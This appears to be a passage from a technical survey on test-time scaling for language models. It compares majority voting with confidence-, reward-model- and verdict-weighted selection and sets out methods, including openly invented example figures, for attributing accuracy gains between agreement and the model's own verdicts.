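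With Ministral3-14B, DeepConf and self-certainty were below 50% on all four benchmarks, so giving more weight to confident responses would tend to favour wrong answers. P(True) was also slightly below 50%. The weights that worked for Taubenfeld and colleagues may therefore work less well for models that reason at length, or on harder problems.

### Weights that come from agreement

The best signal in Iwase and colleagues' comparison was prefix consistency, which uses neither verdicts nor token probabilities. They cut each response off three quarters of the way through, had the model write the rest again, and gave more weight to answers that recurred. On average, this signal scored a right response above a wrong one 69% of the time. With GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad-level science problems, 66.0% of right answers recurred, compared with 22.3% of wrong ones.

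If those rates held on a question with two possible answers, the right answer would win the weighted vote, given enough samples, whenever its probability times 0.660 exceeded the wrong answer's probability times 0.223. That requires the right answer to have a probability above about 25%, compared with 50% for a plain vote. The method uses extra tokens for the rewriting, but at its median it still needed 4.6 times fewer tokens to reach the accuracy at which plain voting levelled off. A finer measure of agreement can therefore improve on a plain vote without any verdict from the model.

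*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) also uses agreement as a weight. It splits 128 samples from the small model Qwen3-1.7B into 16 groups of eight, and each group votes for its most common answer. Groups whose samples disagree pass part of their vote to groups with similar reasoning. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, this raised accuracy from 40.71% with equal group votes to 42.21%. But equal group votes give a unanimous group the same weight as one that is almost evenly split, so the weights may only recover information that the grouping discarded. A plain vote over all 128 samples would be a better baseline. P(True) would not have helped here, since it separated right from wrong answers slightly worse than chance.

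### A reward model beside the vote

The largest increments come from trained reward models, whose scores are evidence from outside the generator. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, studied process reward models, which learn to score reasoning step by step. They derived the best weight for a response with score $s_i$ when the candidates include m different answers:

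$$w_i = \log\frac{P(s_i \mid \text{right})}{P(s_i \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{q(m-1)}{1-q}$$

Here q is the generator's reliability on the question. With two answers, the last term is the log-odds weight for an ordinary voter. The derivation assumes that the responses are independent given the right answer, and that each score depends only on its own response.

When Kuang and colleagues estimated the best weights using answer keys, responses with low scores often had negative weights. Suppose 5% of right responses and 40% of wrong ones get a low score. A low score then contributes log(0.05/0.40), or −2.08, to the response's weight. With q = 0.6 and two answers, the vote contributes 0.41, so the total weight is −1.67. Each such response makes its answer less likely to win, whereas a plain vote would count it in the answer's favour.

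They then tested a simple weight, the score minus a fixed number b, on MATH problems. They chose b using problems with known answers. The table shows the average accuracy over five generators, with 32 samples per problem.

| Reward model | Plain vote | Top-scored response | Vote weighted by score | Vote weighted by score minus b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
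| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.1% |

With Qwen-PRM-7B, the scores added 3.7 points to the plain vote, and subtracting b added another 2.1. Weights based on the full formula did worse, at 60.2%, partly because the estimates of q for individual questions were poor. These estimates were off by more than 0.2 on average for most of the reward models.

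Subtracting b from every score makes an answer's total the sum of its scores minus b times its number of votes. The penalty falls on the vote count, and the scores still count in an answer's favour, so the result does not mean that the reward model has a negative weight. For example, an answer with four responses scoring 0.4 each beats one with two responses scoring 0.7 each by 1.6 to 1.4, but with b = 0.3 it loses by 0.4 to 0.8.

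Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, describes the finding as a negative weight on the reward model. Shu hypothesizes, without testing any reward model, that if a reward model shares the generator's blind spots, the best combination might use its scores to cancel the shared bias. That could explain high scores counting against an answer, but Kuang and colleagues found negative weights for low scores, which need no such explanation.

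Shu's experiments are more informative about where a verifier's accuracy matters. Replacing one of seven right-or-wrong votes can change the majority only if the vote is four to three. In a small test on programming problems, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the replacement votes. It was right 87% of the time overall, but in only 5 of the 14 close cases. A weight based on its overall accuracy would have been far too high for those cases.

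### Asking the model for the most consistent answer

For programs and free text, there may be no repeated answers to weight. In 2023, Chen and colleagues introduced Universal Self-Consistency, which puts all the samples in one prompt and asks the model to choose the most consistent response. The model reads the candidates and picks one, as it would when giving a verdict, but it is told to judge agreement rather than correctness. On questions with short final answers, a model that followed this instruction perfectly would return the most frequent answer, so it would be no more accurate than a majority vote.

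Small models don't follow Universal Self-Consistency's instructions perfectly. In Kang and colleagues' tests with eight samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method got 54.66% of MATH problems right, compared with 58.60% for a plain vote and 49.08% for the first readable answer. It also did worse than voting on the three other benchmarks. Increasing the number of samples to 64 lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 87.32% to 85.65%, while voting improved.

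On programming problems, where an ordinary vote is impossible, the method did worse than greedy decoding with the same Llama model but better than greedy decoding with the larger Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. As in MBR decoding with a language model as judge, a gain on such tasks could come from recognizing either agreement or quality. Beating a vote on tasks with countable answers would be clearer evidence that the model was judging quality despite the instruction.

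### Writing a new answer from several samples

A model can also read several solutions and write a new one. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 do this over ten rounds. The model began with 16 solutions to a problem. In each round it wrote 16 new ones, each after reading four randomly chosen solutions from the previous round. At the end, the program returned one solution at random, so the final choice did not improve accuracy.

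| Method | AIME-25 | HMMT-25 | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 43.91% | 27.17% | 41.85% |
| Ten rounds of revising one solution | 53.33% | 39.17% | 43.5% |
| One round of combining four solutions | 56.51% | 36.15% | 45.91% |
| Ten rounds of combining four solutions | 73.18% | 47.55% | 47.39% |
| Plain vote with an equal number of generations | 68.33% | 35.00% | 48.2% |

HMMT-25 and AIME-25 each have 30 problems, and SuperGPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The vote used as many generations as the ten-round method, but not the same samples, and combining solutions takes additional computation because the model has to read them. Venkatraman and colleagues do not report a vote among the same four solutions, which would be the most useful comparison for the one-round version.

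Copying the most common answer is unlikely to explain the result on HMMT-25. If the model did only that, repeated rounds would tend towards its most probable answer, and accuracy should stay near the 35.00% of a large vote. Combining solutions reached 47.55%, a difference of about four problems. Revising a single solution also beat the vote, even though the model had no other solutions to agree with. The accuracy figures can't show whether the model recognized errors in what it read or simply solved the problem again with more material.

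A new answer can be right even when every solution the model read was wrong, as with the combined list of oceans in the earlier example. But the share of math problems with at least one right solution among the 16 stayed about the same from round to round, while the share of solutions that were right rose towards it. Most of the gain on math therefore seems to come from spreading right answers already in the pool.

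Being able to write solutions also does not guarantee being able to combine them. When Venkatraman and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning on solving problems alone, the ten-round method did worse than with the original model on four of five benchmarks. When the training included combining solutions, the method did significantly better than with the original model on four of the five.

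## Splitting a measured gain between voting and verdicts

A weighted vote uses both agreement among samples and the model's verdicts, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Five measurements on the same candidate pools help separate the two contributions. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measurement | How the program picks an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | at random from the pool | 50% |
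| Vote | the most frequent answer | 62% |
| Verdict alone | the candidate with the highest score | 60% |
| Both combined | a vote weighted by the scores | 65% |
| Coverage | with the answer key | 80% |

The headroom is 30 points. Voting and verdicts together gain 15, and the other 15 are lost on questions whose pools contain a right answer that the combination fails to return. The measurements need to use the same pools because otherwise some of the difference between, for example, 62% and 60% could be due to chance variation between pools.

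### Which source goes first

The number of points we credit to the verdicts depends on whether we add them before or after voting. Voting raises accuracy from 50% to 62%, and adding the verdicts then raises it to 65%, so the verdicts seem to add 3 points. If we start with the verdicts, they raise accuracy from 50% to 60% and seem to add 10 points.

| Order | Points for voting | Points for verdicts | Total |
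|---|---|---|---|
| Voting first | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Verdicts first | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Average of the two orders | 8.5 | 6.5 | 15 |

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for sharing the proceeds of joint work. It gives each contributor its average addition over all possible orders:

$$\text{verdicts} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(60-50)+(65-62)\bigr] = 6.5 \qquad \text{voting} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(62-50)+(65-60)\bigr] = 8.5$$

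The same problem arises whenever several causes produce one change. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the difference between two financial forecasts among the inputs that changed. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists four conditions and notes that only the Shapley value meets all of them: the shares add up to the total, causes that contribute equally get equal shares, a cause that never adds anything gets nothing, and a cause's share of two gains combined is the sum of its shares of each.

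### Points that either source can supply

The two orders give different results because voting and verdicts overlap. Voting alone gains 12 points and verdicts alone gain 10, but together they gain only 15, which is 7 less than the sum. Either source can supply those 7 points alone, so they are credited to whichever source we add first. The Shapley value splits them equally between the two. That is a reasonable way to share credit, but we can't learn from it how the model arrived at its verdicts.

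Two different models could produce these five figures. One might solve each problem again and give a high score to any answer that matches its own. Its verdicts would then be largely an indirect vote, and the 7 points would come from agreement. The other might check each step and give the same score however often an answer appeared, in which case the 7 points would come from judgment. If the right answer is also the most common one on many questions, voting and careful checking will often return the same answer. We therefore can't calculate from the accuracy figures alone which model we have.

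The Shapley value is a poor measure of judgment because it can include information already in the vote count. If the scores copied the vote count, so that voting, verdicts and the combination all reached 62%, the verdicts' Shapley value would be 6 of the 12 points gained. The verdict share would be zero, because it leaves out whatever agreement can supply. In the original example, the verdict share is the 3 points that verdicts add after the vote, or a fifth of the total gain.

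The verdict share also depends on how the program combines the two sources. A weighted vote with badly chosen weights can do worse than a plain vote, even if the scores are informative. A better rule might reach 67% on the same pools and raise the share from 3 points to 5. But if researchers try many rules on the test questions and report the best one, some of the increase will be luck, so they should choose the rule on a separate set of questions.

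Verdicts can also add more when counted after the vote than when counted before it. In an earlier example, 40% of all samples and 55% of accepted samples were right. If the question has two possible answers and the pool is very large, restricting the vote to accepted samples changes its result from always wrong to always right. The verdicts therefore add 15 points if counted first and 100 if counted after the vote. On this question, voting and verdicts work much better together than their separate results would suggest.

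### Rescues and regressions

A net gain of 3 points can hide much larger changes in both directions. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, count these changes separately. They call any replacement of the voted answer an override. An override is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged, so

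$$\text{accuracy change} = \frac{\text{rescues} - \text{regressions}}{\text{cases}}$$

In the invented example, the 3-point gain could come from 3 rescues and no regressions per 100 questions, or from 12 rescues and 9 regressions. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but 12 rescues would show that the verdicts often find right answers that the vote misses. A more cautious rule might keep most of those rescues and avoid some of the regressions.

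Rescues and regressions also have different limits. The vote is wrong on 38 of every 100 questions, and the pool contains the right answer for 18 of them, so selection can make at most 18 rescues. On the other 62, where the vote is right, selection can only produce regressions. If the verdicts rescue half of the 18, overturning 15% of the right votes cancels the whole gain. Verdicts therefore have to be very reliable on questions where the vote is already right, and measuring their accuracy only where the vote is wrong would not show whether they are.

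Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a loss of this kind in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B planned sequences of software tools for disaster-response tasks, such as mapping a flood. GPT-4o then read the three most common plans for each task, without the vote counts, and picked one. In 181 cases the vote was wrong but the right plan was among those three. GPT-4o picked the right plan in 90 of these cases, better than the 66 expected from random choice. But it also overturned 175 of the 1,141 correct votes, so accuracy over all 1,647 cases was 5.2 points lower than with voting alone.

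Most of the regressions occurred where the vote margin was large, because most of the correct votes had large margins. Chen and colleagues therefore tried allowing overrides only when the margin was small. The best margin limit, chosen after seeing the results, gained four cases, but a limit chosen on the other runs lost one. GPT-4o did not produce the plans, so these results concern another model's verdicts rather than a model's own. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same accounting for debates among three different models, where a language model acting as judge also lowered accuracy.

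### Overriding votes on competition problems

Ma and Zhang applied their accounting to three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The models answered 150 questions, 30 from each of five recent math contests. With 16 samples per question, voting was right 78.4% of the time on average, and coverage was 87.7%. A method that selects from these samples could therefore add at most 9.3 points to the vote's accuracy. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

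Ma and Zhang then collected eight more responses per question and overrode the vote if at least five of them agreed on a different answer. They also tried thresholds of six, seven and eight. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two sources of responses, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Agreement required | More reasoning by the same model | Programs written by the same model and executed |
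|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.74 (0.15 to 1.48) | +2.15 (0.37 to 4.15) |
| 6 of 8 | +0.15 (0.00 to 0.37) | +2.59 (1.04 to 4.37) |
| 7 of 8 | no overrides | +2.52 (0.96 to 4.30) |
| 8 of 8 | no overrides | +1.70 (0.52 to 3.19) |

The additional reasoning amounts to eight more votes, because the eight responses came from the same pool of solutions as the original 16 and the model wrote them without seeing any candidate. The 0.74 points therefore come from agreement among responses. The natural comparison would be a plain vote over all 24.

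More reasoning rarely changed the vote because the new responses tended to repeat the same mistakes or split among different answers. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses confirmed the wrong answer in 31% of cases. In another 60%, no answer reached five votes. The new responses overrode the wrong vote in only 4.5% of cases, sometimes with another wrong answer.

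Programs did better, but they add outside evidence. The model wrote code that computed the answer, for example by searching through all possibilities, and a computer ran it. A program can return an answer that none of the 16 samples contained, so the limit of 9.3 points does not apply. Requiring five programs to agree gave 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six eliminated the regressions and reduced rescues only slightly, to 2.59.

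In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B, Ma and Zhang ran a set of programs and also asked the model to predict the outputs of the same programs. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predicted outputs never overrode the vote. This suggests that actually running the programs matters. But all 15 overrides came from five questions, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

In another test, a second model supplied the eight responses. With Qwen3-30B as the helper and a requirement of five matching answers, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy rose by 14 points. Yet a vote among the helper's eight responses alone was 0.4 points more accurate than the combination. Almost all the gain therefore came from replacing a weaker model's answers with those of a stronger one. The same comparison is useful whenever a different model gives the verdicts, because a stronger verifier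 may already know the answer.

### The test of the model's own verdicts

None of these three methods measures what the model's own verdicts add. Ma and Zhang tested that in an earlier experiment, described in an appendix. It started with 16 samples and expanded the pool to 64 if fewer than 80% agreed. Only pools still below 80% agreement were open to correction, and for these the model judged each of the five most common answers four times.

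The first rule overrode the vote when all the positive verdicts supported a single answer. It changed the answer in 12 pools, six of them based on only one positive verdict. A stricter rule overrode the vote only when the model rejected the voted answer all four times and accepted one alternative all four times. The stricter rule raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on each of the experiment's question sets.

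We can't subtract this 0.1 from the 9.3 points of available gain in the main experiment, because the questions, the pool sizes and the conditions for a correction all differed. The strict rule also makes overrides rare even if the verdicts are informative. Suppose each verdict is independent, and the model accepts a right answer 80% of the time and rejects a wrong one 60% of the time. It would reject the wrong answer four times and accept the right one four times in only about 5% of cases. The result shows that this rule was nearly useless, but it is weak evidence about how much the same verdicts could add if they were used better.

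A related test gave a somewhat larger gain. The DeepSeek model answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond in four separate runs, which made 792 pools, and 353 of these qualified for correction. The model then saw the candidate answers and wrote new solutions, and the program overrode the vote if all the new solutions favoured the same alternative. All 13 overrides were rescues, which added 1.6 points over the 792 pools. The gain could come from the model judging the candidates or from it solving the problem again with a short list of answers in view. The 13 pools may include the same question more than once.

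### When one more vote matters

A program can also count a verdict as one vote instead of letting it override the result. Shu studied this with panels of seven samples, each marked right or wrong using the answer key. Another signal was marked the same way, and its mark replaced one of the seven at random. Since this moves the count by at most one, it can change the outcome only when the vote is four to three.

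Suppose three of the seven samples are right. The replacement rescues the panel if it removes one of the four wrong marks, which has a probability of 4/7, and the new signal is right. If four are right, the replacement causes a regression if it removes one of those four and the new signal is wrong. Let $f_3$ and $f_4$ be the shares of close cases with three and four right samples, and let $a_3$ and $a_4$ be the signal's accuracy in each. The average gain in close cases is then

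$$\text{gain} = \frac{4}{7}\bigl[f_3\,a_3 - f_4\,(1-a_4)\bigr]$$

Shu tested this on 190 of the harder MATH-500 problems. GPT-4o-mini produced three panels for each, 570 in total. A single vote decided the result in 59 panels, of which 33 had three right samples and 26 had four. The table compares two signals.

| Signal | Right in all cases | Right in the 59 close cases | Right when three samples were | Right when four samples were | Gain in close cases |
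|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another sample from GPT-4o-mini | 65.4% | 44.1% | 12 of 33 | 14 of 26 | 0.0 points |
| An answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 86.4% | 31 of 33 | 20 of 26 | 24.2 points |

The extra GPT-4o-mini sample had 12 chances of a rescue and 12 of a regression, which offset each other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 31 chances of a rescue and 6 of a regression. Its gain of 24.2 points applies only to the close cases, which are about a tenth of the total, so its gain over all 570 cases is 2.5 points.

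The signal from GPT-4o-mini is another sample from the same model, not an evaluation of a candidate. It was right 65% of the time overall but only 44% of the time in the 59 close cases. This drop is little evidence of how well the model can judge, because close votes occur mainly on questions that the model gets right about half the time. The panels' own samples were right only 49% of the time in these cases, and with so few cases, another sample could easily score 44% by chance.

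We should expect no gain when a program replaces one of seven random samples with another from the same model, because the result is still seven random samples, whose majority is no more likely to be right. The measured gain was exactly zero, with a 95% interval from −9.4 to +9.3 points. The test is therefore a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the same candidates would help.

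Shu also tried to strengthen the signal from GPT-4o-mini. A majority of 17 other samples was right 63.9% of the time, no better than a single sample. Telling the model to act as a meticulous verifier, with the temperature lowered to 0.2, gave 63.5% accuracy. Neither change produced a reliable gain in close cases.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much a signal adds to a vote. Shu randomly changed some of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's right answers to wrong ones until its answers were only as accurate overall as GPT-4o-mini's samples. The altered answers still gained 11.5 points in the close cases, because the added errors fell on easy and difficult questions alike, whereas GPT-4o-mini's own errors are concentrated on the questions where its panels struggle. This concentration is the same correlation across questions that reduces the effective sample size.

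These experiments count right and wrong marks, which requires the answer key. Real voting counts the answers themselves, and wrong answers may differ from one another. Shu therefore repeated the analysis with the actual answers, counting ties as wrong. Under this count, a single replacement can change the winner only if the vote margin is two or less, as it was in 158 of the 570 cases. In these cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's signal raised accuracy by 15.0 points. When the models swapped roles, GPT-4o-mini's signal lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's panels in close cases by 11.2 points when right and wrong marks were counted, but by only 0.9 points with real answers, which could be due to chance. The loss was smaller with real answers because a wrong answer that no other sample gives rarely wins a vote.

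The extra sample from GPT-4o-mini gained 4.5 points in this second analysis, with an interval from 0.9 to 8.3. Shu attributes this to a new sample's tendency to give the model's most common answer, but that can't raise accuracy on average. After the replacement there are still seven samples from the same model, so the expected gain is zero for any fixed voting rule. The result may be luck, or the extra samples may have differed slightly from the panel's, as they were right 65.4% of the time compared with 64.1%. The experiment also used only problems with simple numerical answers, and some of the 59 close cases come from the same problem, so they provide less information than 59 independent cases would.

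### What a study needs to report

To divide a gain between voting and verdicts, a study needs to report at least the following:

1. The accuracy of a random sample, the vote, the verdict alone and both combined, along with coverage, all on the same pools.
2. The rule for combining votes and verdicts, and the questions used to choose it.
3. The numbers of rescues and regressions, broken down by vote margin.
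4. How often each final answer occurs in each pool, how many responses had no readable answer, and how the program breaks ties.
5. The uncertainty of each difference, calculated from paired results on the same questions.

Some studies come close to reporting the results needed to split the gain this way. *FUSE*, for example, reports single-sample accuracy, coverage, majority voting and selection by verifier scores, but its verifiers are outside models, so it doesn't measure the effect of a model's own verdicts. The average accuracy of all samples in the pool is a better baseline than the first sample's accuracy because it estimates the same quantity with less noise.

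The answer counts matter because the result of a vote also depends on how many wrong responses share the same answer. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a pool of 20 responses, 8 of them right. A vote among nine responses drawn at random from the pool is right 20.5% of the time if all the wrong responses give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers. These cases look the same in a log that records only whether each response was right, so a reader can't work out from that log how much of a reported gain voting would have produced.

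Unreadable responses need a separate count for the same reason. If one of three samples is right and the other two have no readable answer, the right answer wins the vote. If the other two give different wrong answers, the vote is a three-way tie, and random tie-breaking returns the right answer only a third of the time. The way a study scores ties can also create an apparent gain from verdicts. Suppose 4% of votes are ties between a right and a wrong answer. If the study counts every tie as wrong, a verdict that breaks ties at random will seem to add 2 percentage points of accuracy.

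For the uncertainty, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between two methods on each question before averaging. If $d_i$ is the difference on question i, $\bar{d}$ is the average difference and there are n questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar{d})^2}$$

When the two methods are a plain vote and a vote combined with verdicts, $d_i$ is 1 for a rescue, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise. Suppose the five invented figures came from 1,000 questions. If we treated 62% and 65% as results from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1.2 to 7.2 points, so the verdicts might have added nothing. With pairing, the interval runs from 1.9 to 4.1 points for 30 rescues and no regressions, and from 0.2 to 5.8 points for 120 rescues and 90 regressions. A reader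 can therefore calculate the interval from the rescue and regression counts.

The same method works for the Shapley value. For each question, we average the gain from verdicts before the vote and the gain after it. The mean of these averages over all questions is the verdicts' 6.5 points, and we calculate the standard error from their spread.

Several pools for the same question still count as one question. Ma and Zhang had nine results per question, from three models with three pools each, but the wrong votes came from only 57 distinct questions. They averaged the repeated pools and kept all results for a question together when they estimated the uncertainty. Questions can also come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. Mistakes of this kind seem common, since *A Calibrated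 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Even a correct calculation can be misleading when overrides are rare. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, unanimous programs overrode the vote on only eight distinct questions and never caused a regression. Resampling these results can't produce a regression, so the estimated uncertainty about regressions is zero. But if the eight questions were independent and the true regression rate for such overrides were 31%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none.

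## Voting against verdicts on the same samples and at equal cost

Researchers credited the gains from multi-agent debate, an early method, to critique. Several copies of one model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, so each copy can notice the others' mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with majority voting. Three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo debated for two rounds on each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. They wrote three responses at the start and three more in each round.

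| Responses | Accuracy of debate | Accuracy of a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single response was right 76.7% of the time, so debate gained more than six points. Debate also slightly beat a vote over three responses, the comparison used by the researchers who proposed it. But a vote over as many responses as the debate used was 2.1 points more accurate than debate after one round and 5.2 points more accurate after two. With 1,319 problems, chance could explain the smaller difference but probably not the larger one. Matching the number of responses also slightly favors debate, because copies that read one another's answers use extra computation.

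Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is a form of voting in which the model does the counting. Debate and a vote over the three opening responses had accuracies within a point of each other, which is what we would expect if the copies of the model mostly switched to the majority view.

In another experiment, the model reviewed a single answer and revised it. On GSM8K, two rounds of review lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7%. When the program used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 84.3%. Stopping there keeps the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so the second result reflects only corrections of wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, using the key also gives the model another guess with fewer options left. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key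 and fell to 41.8% without it.

### Two hundred samples and fifty verdicts on each

Verdicts did much better in a larger experiment by Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the solutions and judged them in three steps:

1. The model wrote 200 solutions to each question at a temperature of 1.5.
2. It judged each solution up to 50 times. For each verdict, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched for errors and decided whether the final answer was right. A solution's score was the share of positive verdicts.
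3. If the three best solutions scored within five percentage points of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. In each comparison it looked for the place where the two solutions diverged and decided which was right there. The program returned the solution that won the most pairings.

The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. LiveBench is a collection of recent test questions, and its reasoning part consists of logic and spatial puzzles.

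| Benchmark | Questions | Vote | Verdicts without comparisons | Verdicts with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |

Each result comes from a single run. The 22-question lead on LiveBench Reasoning is the most reliable because it would exceed two standard errors even if the verdicts had caused as many regressions as these totals allow. The seven-question lead on MATH could reflect anything from seven rescues and no regressions to 35 rescues and 28 regressions. With that many regressions, the lead could easily be chance.

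The model's verdicts on one AIME problem are hard to explain as an indirect vote. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the wrong answer 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. The model accepted that solution in 98% of its verdicts and accepted each solution that gave 1 in at most 36%. A larger vote would not have helped, since 1 was by far the most common answer. Finding the right answer also took some luck, because if the model reaches 601 once in 200 attempts on average, a pool of 200 solutions contains it only 63% of the time.

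### Steps that let candidates inform one another

In the scoring step, the model reads one solution at a time, so the other candidates can't affect its verdict. Agreement can still affect the choice, because the program looks for the highest score and an answer with a hundred solutions has a hundred chances to get a high score by luck. Zhao and colleagues limited this advantage on every benchmark except AIME. To save computation, they first collected ten verdicts on each solution, discarded the solutions that scored below 0.2, and kept at most 15 with the same final answer.

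The comparisons are the only step in which the content of one candidate affects the verdict on another, and they supplied about half of the net gain over voting. Over the four benchmarks, separate verdicts gave 26 more correct answers than voting, and the comparisons added another 24. (A few questions may be counted twice, since LiveBench Math includes some from AIME 2024.) The split varied widely between benchmarks. On the puzzles, separate verdicts supplied 19 of the 22 extra correct answers. On MATH, they did slightly worse than voting, because the three best solutions had an average score of nearly 90% and their scores barely differed.

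When a model compares two candidate solutions, the verdict is still its own, but the second candidate gives it information that it lacks when judging one alone. Zhao and colleagues argue that models often overlook an error unless something points to its location, and if two solutions diverge at step four, the model has a reason to check that step. This may also partly explain why Singh and colleagues found comparisons better than separate scores. Comparing candidates in this way doesn't rely on agreement, as voting does, because the useful information is where the two solutions differ.

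Selecting by verdict also worked better with larger pools, even without comparisons. Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions whose pool contained a right answer and held the number of verdicts per solution fixed. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions, even though each extra wrong solution is another chance for a mistaken verdict. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a right solution written clearly enough to pass every check. They left out the questions that the vote had answered correctly, so the result doesn't show whether larger pools also led the verdicts to replace more right answers with wrong ones.

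Verdicts depended on the format of the question in a way that voting did not. In one LiveBench task, the model had to fill the gaps in a proof with numbered formulas and answer with a list of their numbers. Such a list is hard to restate as a theorem, and choosing answers by verdict got 10 of the 44 questions right, compared with 11 by voting.

The instructions may also have favoured the verdicts. The model got a short prompt to think carefully and step by step when solving a MATH or AIME problem, but several pages of instructions on rigour and detail when judging a solution. Huang and colleagues give an example of how much such a difference can matter. In an earlier study of self-correction, a model had to write a text using every word on a list, and revising its first attempt raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. The original prompt had not clearly asked for every word. With a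 clearer prompt, the first attempt used 81.8% of them, and revising it lowered the share to 75.1%.

A similar control for Zhao and colleagues' experiment would be a majority vote over 200 solutions written under equally demanding instructions. Those instructions might not improve the vote much, since the researchers think loosely written reasoning is better for finding an answer and a formal proof is better for checking one. Rewriting solutions formally modestly reduced the model's checking errors. On practice problems from AIME 2023, the model misjudged 7% of both right and wrong solutions with the rewriting, compared with 11% of right ones and 12% of wrong ones without it.

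### Newer models on competition problems

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain drew eight samples per problem from each of two more recent models on 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems, but it chose a right answer from its own samples on 41.9%. Jain calculates that this recovered 36% of the headroom (the gap between single-sample accuracy and 54.7%), which implies a single-sample accuracy of about 34.7%. The model's selection therefore raised accuracy by about seven points, or six problems. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom.

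To judge these percentages, we need to know the vote's accuracy on the same samples. In Zhao and colleagues' MATH experiment, voting alone recovered 49% of the headroom and verdicts recovered 59%. On the LiveBench puzzles, the figures were 16% and 46%. A recovery of 36% could therefore be less than voting would achieve, or more than twice as much. Jain states that majority voting failed to rescue selection on these problems, where the answers were diverse. That could mean that voting did worse than the model's own choice, or only that it also fell far short of coverage.

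The stronger of the two models had the larger gap between coverage and self-selection, and Jain also concludes that this gap widens as models get better at generating answers. But two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend. The results for outside verifiers are also tentative because the differences amount to only a few problems. A stronger model from another family improved on self-selection by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one did worse by 2.3 points (two problems).

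*LLMs as a Jury* applied a vote and a single language-model verifier to the same 12 solutions from Qwen3-235B. The vote scored 0.8 to 7.0 points higher on five of seven benchmarks, tied on one, and scored 0.1 points lower on the other. This is evidence against self-verification only if Qwen3-235B would judge its own solutions no better than that verifier did. The verifier did worse despite the extra computation its verdicts required, so giving both methods equal computation would be unlikely to help it.

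### What equal cost means

A verdict that includes reasoning can take as much computation as a new solution. Comparing a vote over N samples with verdicts on the same N samples shows which rule chooses better, but it gives the verdicts extra computation that the vote could have spent on more samples. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure cost by the number of tokens the model writes. If each of N samples gets k verdicts, and a verdict is λ times as long as a sample, the total cost in units of one sample is

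$$C = N(1 + \lambda k)$$

Generating 16 samples with four verdicts each takes as much compute as generating 80 samples alone if verdicts are as long as samples (λ = 1), and as much as generating 144 if verdicts are twice as long.

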